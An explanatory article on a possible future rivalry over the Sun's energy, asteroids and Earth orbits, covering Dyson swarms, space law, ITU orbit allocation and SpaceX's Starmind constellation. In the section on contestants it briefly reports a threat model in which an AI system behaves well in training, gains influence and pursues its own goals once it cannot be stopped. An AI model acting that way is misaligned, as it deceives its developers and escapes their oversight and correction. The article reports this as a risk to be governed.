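# The contest over the solar system's energy and matter

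## What there is to take and who might take it

The contest over the solar system's energy and matter is a possible future rivalry in which states, companies or AI systems use automated industry to take orbits, lunar land, asteroids and eventually much of the Sun's light. It has barely begun. *Space governance*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts a little over 10,000 satellites operating in low Earth orbit in mid-2025. Nobody was mining anything beyond Earth at that time. But launch costs have fallen from roughly $50,000 per kilogram for the Space Shuttle to under $1,500 for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, according to the same profile. Advanced AI could then do the work that there are too few people in space to do.

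### Energy and matter

The Sun gives off 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts, according to the International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015). At Earth's distance, that comes to 1,361 watts on each square metre facing the Sun. Earth's cross-section is a disc of 6,378 km radius, or about 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so it catches about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Nearly all the rest leaves the solar system without striking anything.

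Humans use little energy even compared with the sunlight that reaches Earth. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The sunlight reaching Earth is about 9,000 times that figure, and the Sun's total output is about 20 trillion times. An industry that grows by doubling could close these gaps faster than their size suggests. Thirteen doublings of present energy use would match all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and another 31 would match the Sun's total output.

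(Published versions of the fraction vary. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for an Oxford research institute, puts Earth's share at two-billionths, which is about four times too high. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by their colleague Tom Davidson, has less than one billionth, which is right.)

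The other resource at stake is matter, because machines that catch sunlight have to be made of it. The masses below come from Menichella (2026), *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun*. The last column shows how much material per square metre each body would provide if spread over a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance.

| Body | Mass (kg) | Compared with the Moon | Material per square metre |
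|---|---|---|---|
| Main asteroid belt | 2.39 × 10²¹ | 0.03 | 8.5 g |
| Moon | 7.35 × 10²² | 1 | 260 g |
| Mercury | 3.30 × 10²³ | 4.5 | 1.2 kg |
| Jupiter | 1.90 × 10²⁷ | 26,000 | 6.7 tonnes |

The whole asteroid belt has only about 3% of the Moon's mass. Spread over a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance, it would make a film roughly a tenth as heavy as office paper. Mercury would provide more than a kilogram per square metre, which is one reason designs for very large solar projects so often start there. Both figures are crude, because much of any body may be unusable and collectors closer to the Sun need less area. A sphere at Mercury's average distance has only 15% of the surface area of one at Earth's.

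The belt's mass is also concentrated in a few objects. Menichella attributes 39% of it to Ceres and 62% to the four largest objects combined. *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt* (Pitjeva and Pitjev, 2018), which estimates the belt's mass from its gravitational pull on planets and spacecraft, puts small bodies and dust at about 4.5% of the total. An actor that held the four largest asteroids would therefore hold most of the belt's mass.

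The total amount of a resource matters less to a contest than whether one party's use leaves enough for the next. Sunlight and bulk rock will be abundant for a long time at present rates of use, but good locations are scarce. Some orbits around Earth suit communications or computing far better than others. A few places near the Moon's poles have both long hours of sunlight and ice nearby. Few asteroids pass close enough to Earth, at low enough speed, to be easy to reach. In Menichella's inventory, the near-Earth asteroids and two much more distant groups, the Trojans and Hildas, together have only about a ninth of the asteroid belt's mass.

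This abundance can end abruptly, though. An industry that takes 1% of the Sun's output would need more than all of it after seven doublings. Rivals would probably come into conflict over places first, and over sunlight itself only later, if growth continued.

### The Dyson swarm

The idea of taking a star's entire output goes back to a short paper from June 1960 by the physicist Freeman Dyson. *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* proposed a way for astronomers to find alien civilisations. Dyson argued that matter and energy set the final limits on how far a technical species can expand, and that in a system like ours those limits would be the mass of Jupiter and the full radiation of the Sun. A civilisation that reached them would hide its star behind the structures it built, but its waste heat would still escape as infrared radiation at a wavelength of about 10 microns,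 which astronomers should look for.

Dyson used three calculations to argue that the idea was "not absurd". Growth of 1% a year would multiply population and industry a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would take about 10⁴⁴ ergs (10³⁷ joules), as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would form a layer two to three metres thick, enough for living space and machinery. Dyson suggested that this might have happened in other systems but expressly declined to predict it for ours.

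In a reply quoted in Wikipedia's *Dyson sphere*, Dyson described a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits and called a solid shell or ring "mechanically impossible". The term Dyson swarm comes from this description and means a very large number of separate solar collectors that together capture a sizeable part of the Sun's output. Many readers pictured a solid ball around the Sun. Live Science's *'Dyson sphere' legacy* recounts that Dyson later blamed the phrase "artificial biosphere", which science fiction writers took up.

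The difference matters a good deal politically because a shell is useless until it is finished and can have only one builder. A swarm produces power from the first collector onward, any number of parties can add to it, and its owner can use the early output to build more. Dyson's version also had to be habitable, so it needed as much material as Jupiter contains. Collectors that only make power or run computers could be thousands of times lighter per square metre, and Mercury might supply enough material for them.

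### Two explosions

Dyson's estimate of 3,000 years assumed growth of 1% a year. The claim that a contest could begin within years or decades depends on much faster growth.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does most AI research and its abilities rise very fast. AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more researchers or more capable ones, and those would find better algorithms again. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that, with no extra chips, this loop sustains itself only if twice the research effort makes the algorithms at least twice as good. Otherwise, each round adds less than the one before and progress levels off. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse judged the odds of a self-accelerating loop to be about even. They argued that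 without such a loop, ordinary growth in chips and efficiency would probably still squeeze a century of technological progress into a decade once AI matches human research effort, even after allowing for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment. By August 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, according to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

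An industrial explosion is the physical counterpart, in which production grows very fast once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. Today a new factory needs new workers, who can't be manufactured. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could reproduce itself if robots and chips replaced labour. The doubling time, or how long a self-expanding industry takes to double in size, is roughly one year, or somewhat under two with construction delays. If owners reinvested only half of what they made, it would be about 20 months. The first doublings would be slower because the robots do not yet exist, and electricity generation would take about four years to double from today's level.

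Binder's estimate is a strong answer to the view that growth on this scale is physically impossible, because it assumes no new technology beyond AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. It gives little indication of when that AI will arrive (Binder mentions 2030 and 2050 as equally open). It also can't settle how fast industry would grow off Earth, because the 2017 tables describe American factories with air, water, roads and suppliers around them, and a plant on the Moon or Mercury would have none of these. Binder's treatment of leftover human tasks also looks less reassuring for growth far beyond Earth's economy. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short, which is plenty for a boom on Earth. But that is fewer than five of the 44 doublings between present energy use and the Sun's output, so anyone trying to reach that output would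 have to automate the remaining tasks early on.

### The contestants

An AI-empowered actor is one whose power rests on advanced AI and automated industry. It need not be a country, though states are the obvious candidates. Davidson treats the United States and China as the most likely leaders in AI, and both have proposed plans for a Moon base. A bloc could be stronger than either. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but together with its allies it produces more than half. Davidson thinks such a bloc, held together by ideology or fear of its rivals, is a more plausible candidate than a single country to outgrow everyone else.

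In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to operate up to one million satellites as orbital data centres, about a hundred times as many as were working in low orbit in mid-2025. The notice from the FCC (2026) quotes the company's description of the system as a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use its star's full power. The stated purpose was to meet demand for computing "driven by AI", as Fortune (2026) reported. In June Elon Musk, who runs the company, set out a path from about one gigawatt of orbital computing by the end of 2027 to a long-term goal of one terawatt, with an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon later on, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *史上最大IPO前夜，马斯克把自己的太空算力蓝图公开了* (2026). One terawatt is about a twentieth of present human power use and less than three parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's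 output. The plan is therefore evidence of ambition and of who might want the good orbits, but not yet of an attempt to capture a large share of the Sun's energy.

Davidson considers whether a company could outgrow whole countries. In a scenario generous to the company, it has a monopoly on the best AI, acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, and has nine months before competitors catch up. Its capital would have to double every month to pass the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Davidson doubted this would happen immediately after human-level AI, but added in a note that it was more plausible after an intelligence explosion. The government would also have strong reasons to intervene.

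Two other contestants are harder to picture and restrain. A small group might seize a state and use obedient AI systems to run the bureaucracy and economy without the cooperation that rulers have always needed. Davidson notes that such a group could block trade and hoard technology in ways that a divided democracy would not. AI systems might also pursue aims of their own. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a system with goals at odds with its developers' could behave well in training, gain influence, and act on those goals once nobody could stop it. Treaties can bind states, and states can license or seize companies, but neither method works against a group that has already captured the state or an AI system that nobody controls.

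### A lead that outlasts its cause

Technological leads usually fade because others copy. MacAskill and Moorhouse warned in March 2025 that a leader in AI could use a temporary lead to take resources in space, and would still hold them after rivals caught up technically. The leader could come to dominate everyone else without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer in absolute terms. They compare this to Russia, which grew from a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s to an empire with 50 times the territory by 1900, partly through better military technology. Russia has been through several political collapses since, and they attribute much of the modern state's remaining power to the land it inherited.

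The comparison with Russia shows that territory can outlast the advantage that won it. It does not show that territory can be won peacefully, since Russia took much of its land by force from people who lived there. The case for a peaceful taking rests instead on the asteroids and Mercury having no inhabitants to conquer. Rivals on Earth might still resist, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids national appropriation.

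The outcome they fear would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. By the definition Davidson quotes, an actor has one when its advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Davidson distinguishes two ways space could lead to this. If each country took a share of the solar system in proportion to its economy, no country would gain on the others, but one that had 90% of world output at the time could keep that position permanently. A country with 60% could end up with nearly everything only if starting first brought some further advantage, and Davidson leaves open whether it would.

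MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a race for stars beyond the solar system, across some 10 billion reachable galaxies, and they expect it to become feasible soon after the first industry in space. If the two races came close together in time, or if the other stars were the greater prize, rules for the solar system might be the wrong thing to work on first. So it matters whether the contest over the Sun's energy and the nearby planets would come before an interstellar race, and whether rivals would be more willing to threaten, block or attack one another over a single Sun than over more stars than any of them could use.

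## What present law allows an actor to take

The first race for the solar system's energy or matter would start under the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, better known as the Outer Space Treaty. It dates from January 1967, before anyone had landed on the Moon, and its parties include the United States, China and Russia. Five of its seventeen short articles settle most of what present law can settle about taking things in space.

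### The treaty's rules on use and ownership

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty makes outer space free for all states to explore and use "on a basis of equality", with free access to all areas of celestial bodies. States must use it for the benefit of all countries, but the treaty has no formula for sharing the benefits and no limit on how much one state may use.

The main limit is Article II, which prohibits national appropriation of outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Appropriation here means making a place or thing one's own to the exclusion of others. A state therefore gains no title by planting a flag or by running a base for fifty years.

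Article VI largely prevents companies from claiming what states can't, even though the ban refers to "national" appropriation. It makes states internationally responsible for what their companies do in space, and requires states to authorise and continually supervise them. A company that claimed a crater would also need some state's courts to uphold the claim, and by upholding it the state would be acting as sovereign over the crater.

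Under Article VIII, however, equipment still belongs to its owner wherever it is, even if it was built on a celestial body, and the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it. Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" to one another's interests. A state with reason to believe that its plans would cause potentially harmful interference must consult the others before it proceeds, and a state that fears interference may ask for consultation. The article gives no state a veto and sets no deadline for the talks.

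Martinez and Johnson (2026), in *Is space a Global Common?*, argue that under Article II no amount of use or occupation can give a state territory, but that the article does not prohibit the use or occupation itself. On their reading, a state could cover a lunar plain with machinery without breaching the article, but it would gain no title to the plain. They also deny that humanity owns space in common. The phrase "province of all mankind" in Article I describes the exploration and use of space, and none of the five UN space treaties contains the words "global common". An article in the online magazine The Space Review takes the opposing view that Articles I and II express the principle of *res communis*, a thing common to all.

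This disagreement would matter to a latecomer who found the good places already occupied. A co-owner could demand a share, but someone with only a freedom to use space could complain only of obstruction. Martinez and Johnson are more persuasive on the treaty's wording. Their case is weaker where they argue that Article I's guarantee of access prevents places in space from being closed off, because a rival's machines can still physically block the way.

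### Who owns what a miner digs up

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars nations from appropriating the ground on celestial bodies. Lawyers disagree about whether the ban also covers material dug out of the ground, because the treaty never mentions resources.

The usual argument for private ownership is an analogy with fishing. No state can own any part of the high seas, but a trawler's owner can keep and sell the catch, so the argument goes that freedom to use space should include keeping the ore. Luxembourg's legislators relied partly on this analogy when they wrote their space-resources law, according to Chambers' *Luxembourg law on the exploration and use of space resources*. Sundahl, in *Space Resources*, adds that bringing all the water, oxygen and fuel for a permanent settlement from Earth would cost too much, so people who oppose all extraction are "on the wrong side of history".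 The cost is a good reason to want a rule that permits mining, but it is not much evidence of what states agreed to in 1967.

One objection to comparing space mining with fishing on the high seas is that the two are governed by different rules. The law of the sea lists fishing among the freedoms of the high seas, whereas the Outer Space Treaty lists exploration, use and scientific investigation. Article II of the treaty also bars appropriation "by means of use", a phrase missing from the rule against owning the high seas. Fish also reproduce, and catching them leaves the sea in place, whereas continued mining would eventually remove the body that nobody may appropriate. Minerals on the deep seabed may be the closer comparison, and the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea put those under an international authority.

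American, Soviet, Japanese and Chinese missions have all brought back rock or dust, and their governments have treated it as theirs. The Apollo landings brought back the most, 382 kg. This practice is decent evidence that a state may keep samples, but much weaker evidence that it may take the whole asteroid belt.

### National laws and the Artemis Accords

*Space resources in the evolutionary course of space lawmaking* compares the treaty to the US Constitution because both set out open-ended principles and leave the rules for specific activities to later lawmaking. For most of the space age, states worked out the details by negotiating with one another. Since 2015, some have done so by passing their own laws.

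The United States legislated first, in 2015. Its act, now in the United States Code's *Space Resource Commercial Exploration and Utilization* (2023), allows a US citizen engaged in commercial recovery of a space resource to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" whatever the citizen obtains, subject to the country's international obligations. The right covers only what the citizen has obtained, so reaching an asteroid first does not give title to the whole asteroid. The act is loosely drafted. It defines a space resource as any "abiotic resource in situ in outer space", and land is abiotic too, according to another article in The Space Review. It also leaves "commercial recovery" undefined. A presidential order of April 2020 stated that the United States does not view space as a global commons and instructed the State Department to seek foreign support for mining.

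Luxembourg's *Law of July 20th 2017* (2017) opens by stating that space resources "are capable of being owned". The English version of Luxembourg's *Draft law on the exploration and use of space* (2016) used "appropriated" instead of "owned", and Article II rules out appropriation. According to The Space Review's *Luxembourg's law on space resources rests on a contentious relationship*, the government had to amend an earlier draft after negative advice from the country's Council of State. The final law requires a written authorisation for each mission and does not apply to orbital positions.

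Japan's *Act on the Promotion of Business Activities* (2021) has the most precise rule on when ownership begins. A licensed operator owns resources mined under its approved plan once it possesses them with the intention of owning them. The government normally publishes the place, methods and duration of the work. The act may not unjustly harm other states' freedom to use space.

The newest rules are in the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (204) of 2025 Regarding the Space Resources Regulations* (2025). They give authorised operators property rights over the resources they extract, and let the national space agency determine "priority rights at the national level", which presumably means which of its own licensees comes first. Their definition of a resource, taken from the UAE's *Federal Decree by Law No. (46) of 2023* (2023), covers any non-living resource in outer space.

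None of these laws binds another state. Japan and Luxembourg could license different companies to mine the same patch of lunar ice, and no international body has the power to choose between them. A non-governmental working group that met from 2016 to 2020 proposed a framework to fill this gap, but states have not turned it into law. The framework, which Hoffman summarises in *The Hague Building Blocks*, would give operators priority rights and recognise rights over extracted material.

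The closest thing to a shared position is NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), a non-binding set of principles for civil activity on the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids. In Section 10, the signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The word "inherently" leaves open the possibility that some extraction does, but doesn't specify how much. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*).

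China and Russia have not signed. *Japan passes space resources law* (Foust, 2021) reports that Russia's space chief criticised national resource laws in June 2021. Neither country has ratified the Moon Agreement of 1979, which treats lunar resources as the common heritage of mankind and has only 17 parties. China's position is less clear than Russia's. By staying out of both texts, it has remained free to mine or to object to mining by others. Under the ordinary rules of interpretation, later practice settles a treaty's meaning when it shows that the parties agree. Seventy-seven signatures carry weight, but without China and Russia they don't show that the parties agree.

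### One collector, one asteroid, one fence

A single collector in orbit around the Sun is the easiest case. Article I permits the use and Article VIII protects the machine. Lawyers generally count stars as celestial bodies, so Article II applies to the Sun, but catching light that has already left the Sun claims no part of it. A collector of one square kilometre at Earth's distance would intercept about 1.4 gigawatts, less than four parts in a billion billion of the Sun's output. Its owner would need a licence from a state but no one's permission to occupy the orbit. The International Telecommunication Union coordinates radio frequencies and their associated orbits around Earth, but no body allots positions around the Sun. The Artemis Accords don't apply there either. According to *The Artemis Accords and International Space Law*, they cover only the Moon, Mars, comets, asteroids and the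 routes and points between them, which excludes both Mercury and the orbits where a Dyson swarm would go.

The four national laws allow asteroid mining, but whether the treaty does is disputed. A licensed American company would own the material it extracted but not the asteroid, and a rival could lawfully land beside the company. This distinction has a practical effect while most of the asteroid remains, but a company that processed the whole asteroid would own all its material without ever having claimed the asteroid, leaving nothing for Article II to protect from appropriation.

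The rules on machines would also be hard to apply to self-expanding industry. Article VII bases liability for a space object on its launch, and Article VIII bases jurisdiction over it on its registration. If a factory on an asteroid made collectors from local metal and released them into solar orbit, some state would still be responsible for the operator under Article VI, but it is unclear which state, if any, would count as having launched the collectors.

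Fencing off a lunar site comes closest to a plain breach. Article I guarantees access to all areas of the Moon, and Article XII opens stations and equipment there to other parties' representatives, on a basis of reciprocity and with reasonable notice. An operator may lock its habitat because it owns the habitat. It may also ask others to keep a distance for safety, which is the idea behind the safety zones in the Accords. It can't lawfully close off bare ground, but it could limit access by covering the ground with solar panels and excavators, since it would own every machine and visitors would have to avoid interfering with normal operations.

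### A swarm that leaves no sunlight for others

One argument holds that building a Dyson swarm is already legal because it would repeat, many times over, things already done or permitted. Space agencies have brought back asteroid material and kept it. American law lets citizens own what they mine in space. NASA's Parker Solar Probe already runs on sunlight in orbit around the Sun, and no state has treated that as unlawful.

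This argument holds for the early stages if the builder has a licence from a state that accepts ownership of extracted material. It is much weaker for a finished swarm. The OSIRIS-REx mission returned about 120 grams of an asteroid, and one probe's solar panels deprive nobody of anything. Nobody had reason to object to either, so the lack of objections is weak evidence of how states would respond to someone taking all the Sun's light.

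A swarm that captured all the Sun's light would leave other states free to use space but with no sunlight to use, which is hard to reconcile with use "on a basis of equality" under Article I. The builder would also owe other states due regard and prior consultation under Article IX, since collectors close to the Sun would shade any that others had placed farther out. Lawyers could argue either way on Article II. Taking all the light looks like appropriation "by means of use", but on Martinez and Johnson's reading the builder would have no title to the space the swarm filled, and might not want one. Completing such a swarm would probably be unlawful, though more clearly under the vague duties of Articles I and IX than under Article II's ban on appropriation.

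The treaty has no test for when use becomes appropriation. A reasonable one is whether a newcomer with the same technology could still do what the first user did. A single collector passes this test, as does a mine on one small asteroid among many. Machinery covering a scarce lunar ridge fails it, whatever its owner claims. A swarm of collectors using 1% of the Sun's output would pass, but would fail after seven more doublings, which would take about seven years at Binder's doubling time for industry on Earth. No single added collector would turn use into appropriation, so rivals would have to object to the whole plan while its effects were still small.

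The licensing state is the first enforcer and can refuse or withdraw permission. This works against a company whose government wants to stop it. If the government is the builder, or the builder has captured the government, enforcement is left to other states, which can request consultations, protest, impose sanctions or refuse to recognise the builder's title. The treaty sets up no court or inspectorate. The visiting rights in Article XII apply to installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, not to collectors orbiting the Sun. Under Article XVI a state can leave the treaty on one year's notice, and its industry might double once in that year.

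Refusing to recognise title would hurt a company that needs loans, insurance and buyers on Earth. It would do little to an actor that used the metal to build more collectors and the power to run its own computers, because that actor would have nothing to sell.

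## Orbits around Earth: how they are allotted and how they fill up

Earth orbit is the only part of space where states already have a working procedure for deciding whose claim comes first. The procedure dates from a time when there were few satellites, and it regulates radio frequencies much more closely than the physical space satellites occupy. SpaceX's plan for a million data-centre satellites, which US regulators approved in November 2026, largely bypasses this procedure.

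### Which orbits are scarce

The geostationary orbit is a ring 35,786 km above the equator. A satellite there circles Earth once a day, so it stays above one spot and a fixed dish can point at it permanently. The ring is about 265,000 km around and has plenty of physical room, but radio interference limits how many satellites can use it. Two satellites that serve the same region on the same frequencies generally need to be two or three degrees apart, which leaves 120 to 180 positions in any one band.

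Low orbits fill up because they are cheaper to reach than higher ones and signals take less time to travel to and from them. Below about 600 km, thin air also drags a dead satellite down within years, while at 900 km it can stay up for centuries, so operators of large constellations have crowded into the lower shells (narrow ranges of altitude). The European Space Agency counted 16,910 satellites in orbit in early 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026). Elon Musk controls two thirds of the active ones, according to a report in The Independent quoted in Grossman's *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (2026).

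Dawn-dusk orbits are valuable for data centres in space, which need power more than they need a short signal path. Earth's bulge at the equator slowly turns the plane of an orbit. At each altitude, one tilt, a little past the poles, makes the plane turn about one degree a day, which keeps it at a constant angle to the Sun. If the plane also follows the line between day and night, the satellite crosses the equator at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time and has sunlight almost all year. Only two planes at any given altitude meet both conditions. Satellites in one travel in nearly the opposite direction to satellites in the other, and would meet at a relative speed of about 15 km per second where the planes cross.

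### How the ITU decides who comes first

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, administers a binding treaty called the Radio Regulations. Its procedure for a large constellation is roughly as follows.

1. The operator's government sends the ITU a description of the orbits, frequencies and power levels. Companies can't file for themselves. The date on which the ITU receives a complete request fixes the system's place in the queue and starts a seven-year clock.
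2. The ITU publishes the request, and governments that expect interference have four months to respond. The later filer has to reach terms with the earlier ones, usually through talks between the operators' engineers about power limits and coverage.
3. Within the seven years, the operator must place at least one working satellite in a stated orbit and keep it there for 90 days in a row.
4. The government notifies the ITU, which records the frequencies in its Master Register. Later users must then avoid causing harmful interference to the system.
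5. In the main bands that constellations use, the operator must deploy 10% of its satellites within two years after the seven-year period, 50% within five and all of them within seven. If it falls short, the ITU scales down the recorded size of the system.

States added the fifth step in 2019. Before that, a single satellite could secure the rights of a constellation of thousands.

The procedure rewards early filing, and filing costs very little compared with building a satellite. "Paper satellites" are systems that exist only as filings, made to hold or sell a place in the queue. Around 1990, for example, Tonga filed for 16 geostationary positions, far more than a small island kingdom could use. After protests it kept about six and rented positions to foreign operators. In 2021, Rwanda filed for constellations with more than 300,000 satellites, many times the number then in orbit.

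The 2019 milestones make it harder to keep a constellation on file forever without building it, but a filer can still hold its place for nine years with one satellite. During that time, later filers must plan around a constellation that may never exist. If industry in space came to double every year or two, the whole contest over good orbits could be over within those nine years.

### The Bogotá Declaration

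Some governments objected to a queue that favoured whoever could launch first. In December 1976, Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and other equatorial states declared in Bogotá that the parts of geostationary orbit above their territory belonged to them. They argued that the orbit exists because of Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource of the countries below, not part of outer space. The Outer Space Treaty doesn't define where space begins, so they said its Article II ban on national appropriation did not apply. They also said that anyone who wanted to keep a satellite there would need their consent.

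The physical argument was weak, because the gravity of the whole Earth holds a satellite in orbit, not just that of the ground directly beneath it. The legal argument was not much better, because a satellite 36,000 km up is in outer space on any ordinary reading. But the claim probably failed mainly because the countries making it could not enforce it. None of them could remove a satellite, and the countries that launched satellites continued to do so without asking permission.

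The equatorial states had more success with the complaint behind their claim. In 1982, ITU members wrote into their convention that access to orbits should take account of developing countries' needs and "the geographical situation of particular countries". By the end of the decade, they had agreed a plan that reserves at least one geostationary position, in certain frequency bands, for every country. States without launchers thus won a guaranteed share while there was still room. No comparable plan reserves room in low orbit.

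### Starmind

Unlike the countries behind the Bogotá claim, SpaceX has rockets and says it claims no territory. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved up to one million satellites for the company's Starmind project. These would add to the 42,000 satellites that SpaceX plans for Starlink, its internet network, according to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*.

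The approval allows six combinations of altitude and tilt. The altitudes lie between 500 and 1,002 km, whereas SpaceX had asked for up to 2,000 km, as EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reported. SpaceX must have one satellite working by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. These deadlines fall seven, nine, twelve and fourteen years after approval, the same intervals as in the ITU's rules. SpaceX had asked to be exempt from deployment deadlines, according to the FCC's notice of February 2026.

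Jin (2026), in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, cites estimates of up to 30 to 50 satellites per flight of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, with serial production from late 2027. Even at 50 per flight, launching a million satellites by the last deadline would take 20,000 flights, or about four a day for 13 years, before any replacements. The approval is therefore poor evidence that the million will fly, though it does show that one national regulator was willing to approve all of them at once.

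SpaceX's *Starmind* gives each satellite an average of 120 kilowatts of computing power. A million would use 120 gigawatts, which is large by the standards of today's data centres but only about 0.6% of the world's present energy use, or roughly 3% of its electricity, and about three parts in ten million billion of the Sun's output. According to Jin, Musk has since spoken of solar arrays of more than 250 kilowatts per satellite. That would bring the total to 250 gigawatts, about 1.3% of world energy use, and Musk's long-term goal of one terawatt would still need about four million such satellites. Quartz (2026) described the June design as having 150 kilowatts of panels at 250 watts per square metre, so a million satellites would carry about 600 square kilometres of panels. The panels would not noticeably reduce the sunlight reaching Earth, but the satellites would affect other operators.

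### Conditions and objections

The FCC's approval formally covers only the satellites' backup radio links, as Radar Digital's *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million AI satellites* (2026) explained. The satellites would communicate mainly by laser. SpaceX may use the radio links only if they cause no harmful interference, and it has no right to protection from interference from others. The licence runs for 15 years from the first working satellite.

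SpaceX wanted the option of moving old satellites from above 600 km into disposal orbits or orbits around the Sun, instead of burning them up in the atmosphere. The FCC found the information insufficient and deferred the question, so SpaceX will need a change to its licence before it launches satellites that depend on those methods. This requirement applies to four of the six altitude bands, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026).

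Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society formally opposed the application, but the FCC rejected their petitions. The astronomers said they were "disheartened and dismayed". Smith reported that the FCC said effects on astronomy and the environment lie outside its jurisdiction. According to the astronomers, no other US agency considers those effects when licensing satellites. Foreign governments had even less say. Boucher (2026) reports in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* that the first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian ones.

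Amazon argued both that SpaceX was unlikely to build the system and that approving it would harm competition. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) called this a contradiction, but both claims can be true, because a constellation that never flies can still discourage others from planning to use its altitudes. This is the usual complaint about paper satellites. SpaceX's reply is stronger on frequencies, because it did not ask for exclusive use and so would not block other operators.

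The FCC was also not impartial. In March, while the application was pending, its chairman, Brendan Carr, publicly rebuked Amazon for falling about 1,000 satellites short of its own deployment deadline. On the day of the approval, Carr wrote that Starmind and its competitors would extend "America's lead in Super Intelligence". If the FCC sees orbital computing as part of a national race, it has little reason to hold back the strongest American company for the sake of foreign latecomers.

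### Rival constellations

Other operators want to use the same region of space, but on a much smaller scale. IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites* lists a Chinese filing with the ITU for about 200,000 satellites, Google's Project Suncatcher, and TeraWave, a network from Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin.

| System | Satellites planned | Position |
|---|---|---|
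| Starmind (SpaceX) | 1,000,000 | Approved; prototypes due in 2027 |
| Chinese ITU filings of December 2025 | About 200,000 | Filed |
| Starlink (SpaceX) | 42,000 | About 11,000 in orbit |
| Qianfan (China) | About 15,000 | Launching |
| Guowang (China) | About 13,000 | Launching |
| TeraWave (Blue Origin) | 5,408 | Announced January 2026 |
| Three-Body (China, computing) | 2,800 | First 12 launched in May 2025 |
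| Suncatcher (Google, computing) | 81 in a sample cluster | Two test satellites due in 2027 |

Most of the new Chinese filing consists of two constellations of 96,714 satellites each. The filing looks more like a way to hold a place in the queue than a plan to build, but much the same is true of Starmind for now. Google's design is much smaller but also uses a dawn-dusk orbit, at about 650 km. Smith reported that the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, lists nine companies planning orbital data centres. Five are American and need FCC approval, which only SpaceX has so far.

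In October 2026 the FCC approved another SpaceX system, with 15,000 satellites that would connect directly to phones from very low orbit (SatNews, 2026).

### How many satellites fit

In a March 2026 filing, SpaceX put the volume of space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km at 1.1 trillion cubic kilometres and said Starmind would take up 0.005% of it. The company concluded there is room for several competing systems of similar size, which implies room for at least a few million satellites.

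SpaceX calculated its 0.005% figure correctly, but the figure measures the wrong thing. The company drew a tube one kilometre wide around each of the 1,544 orbital paths in its sample layout and added up the tubes. Ten times as many satellites on the same paths would produce the same figure, so it doesn't show how closely the satellites follow one another or what happens when one stops responding.

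In the sample layout, about half the satellites, close to 500,000, would be in sun-synchronous orbits, which include the dawn-dusk ones. One group has 22 paths between 707 and 744 km, with 11,131 satellites on each. Satellites on the same path would be 4 km apart, and one would pass any given point on it about every half second. If the paths are evenly spread, they lie less than 2 km apart in altitude. A single operator controlling every satellite could run such a formation, but two operators could hardly do so unless they shared data and trusted each other's steering.

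SpaceX's best evidence that it could run Starmind safely is its record with Starlink. It has operated more than 10,000 satellites, moves them to avoid collisions at a much lower risk threshold than other operators use, and reported only one inactive satellite in orbit in March. But Starlink satellites fly low enough for air drag to bring down failed ones within a few years. The sample Starmind layout lies entirely above 680 km, where that takes much longer. If 1% of a million satellites failed there before they could leave, they would add 10,000 uncontrolled objects, more than half the number of satellites in orbit in early 2026. SpaceX says it will test satellites at low altitude first and expand in phases, which would catch design faults early but not failures from ageing.

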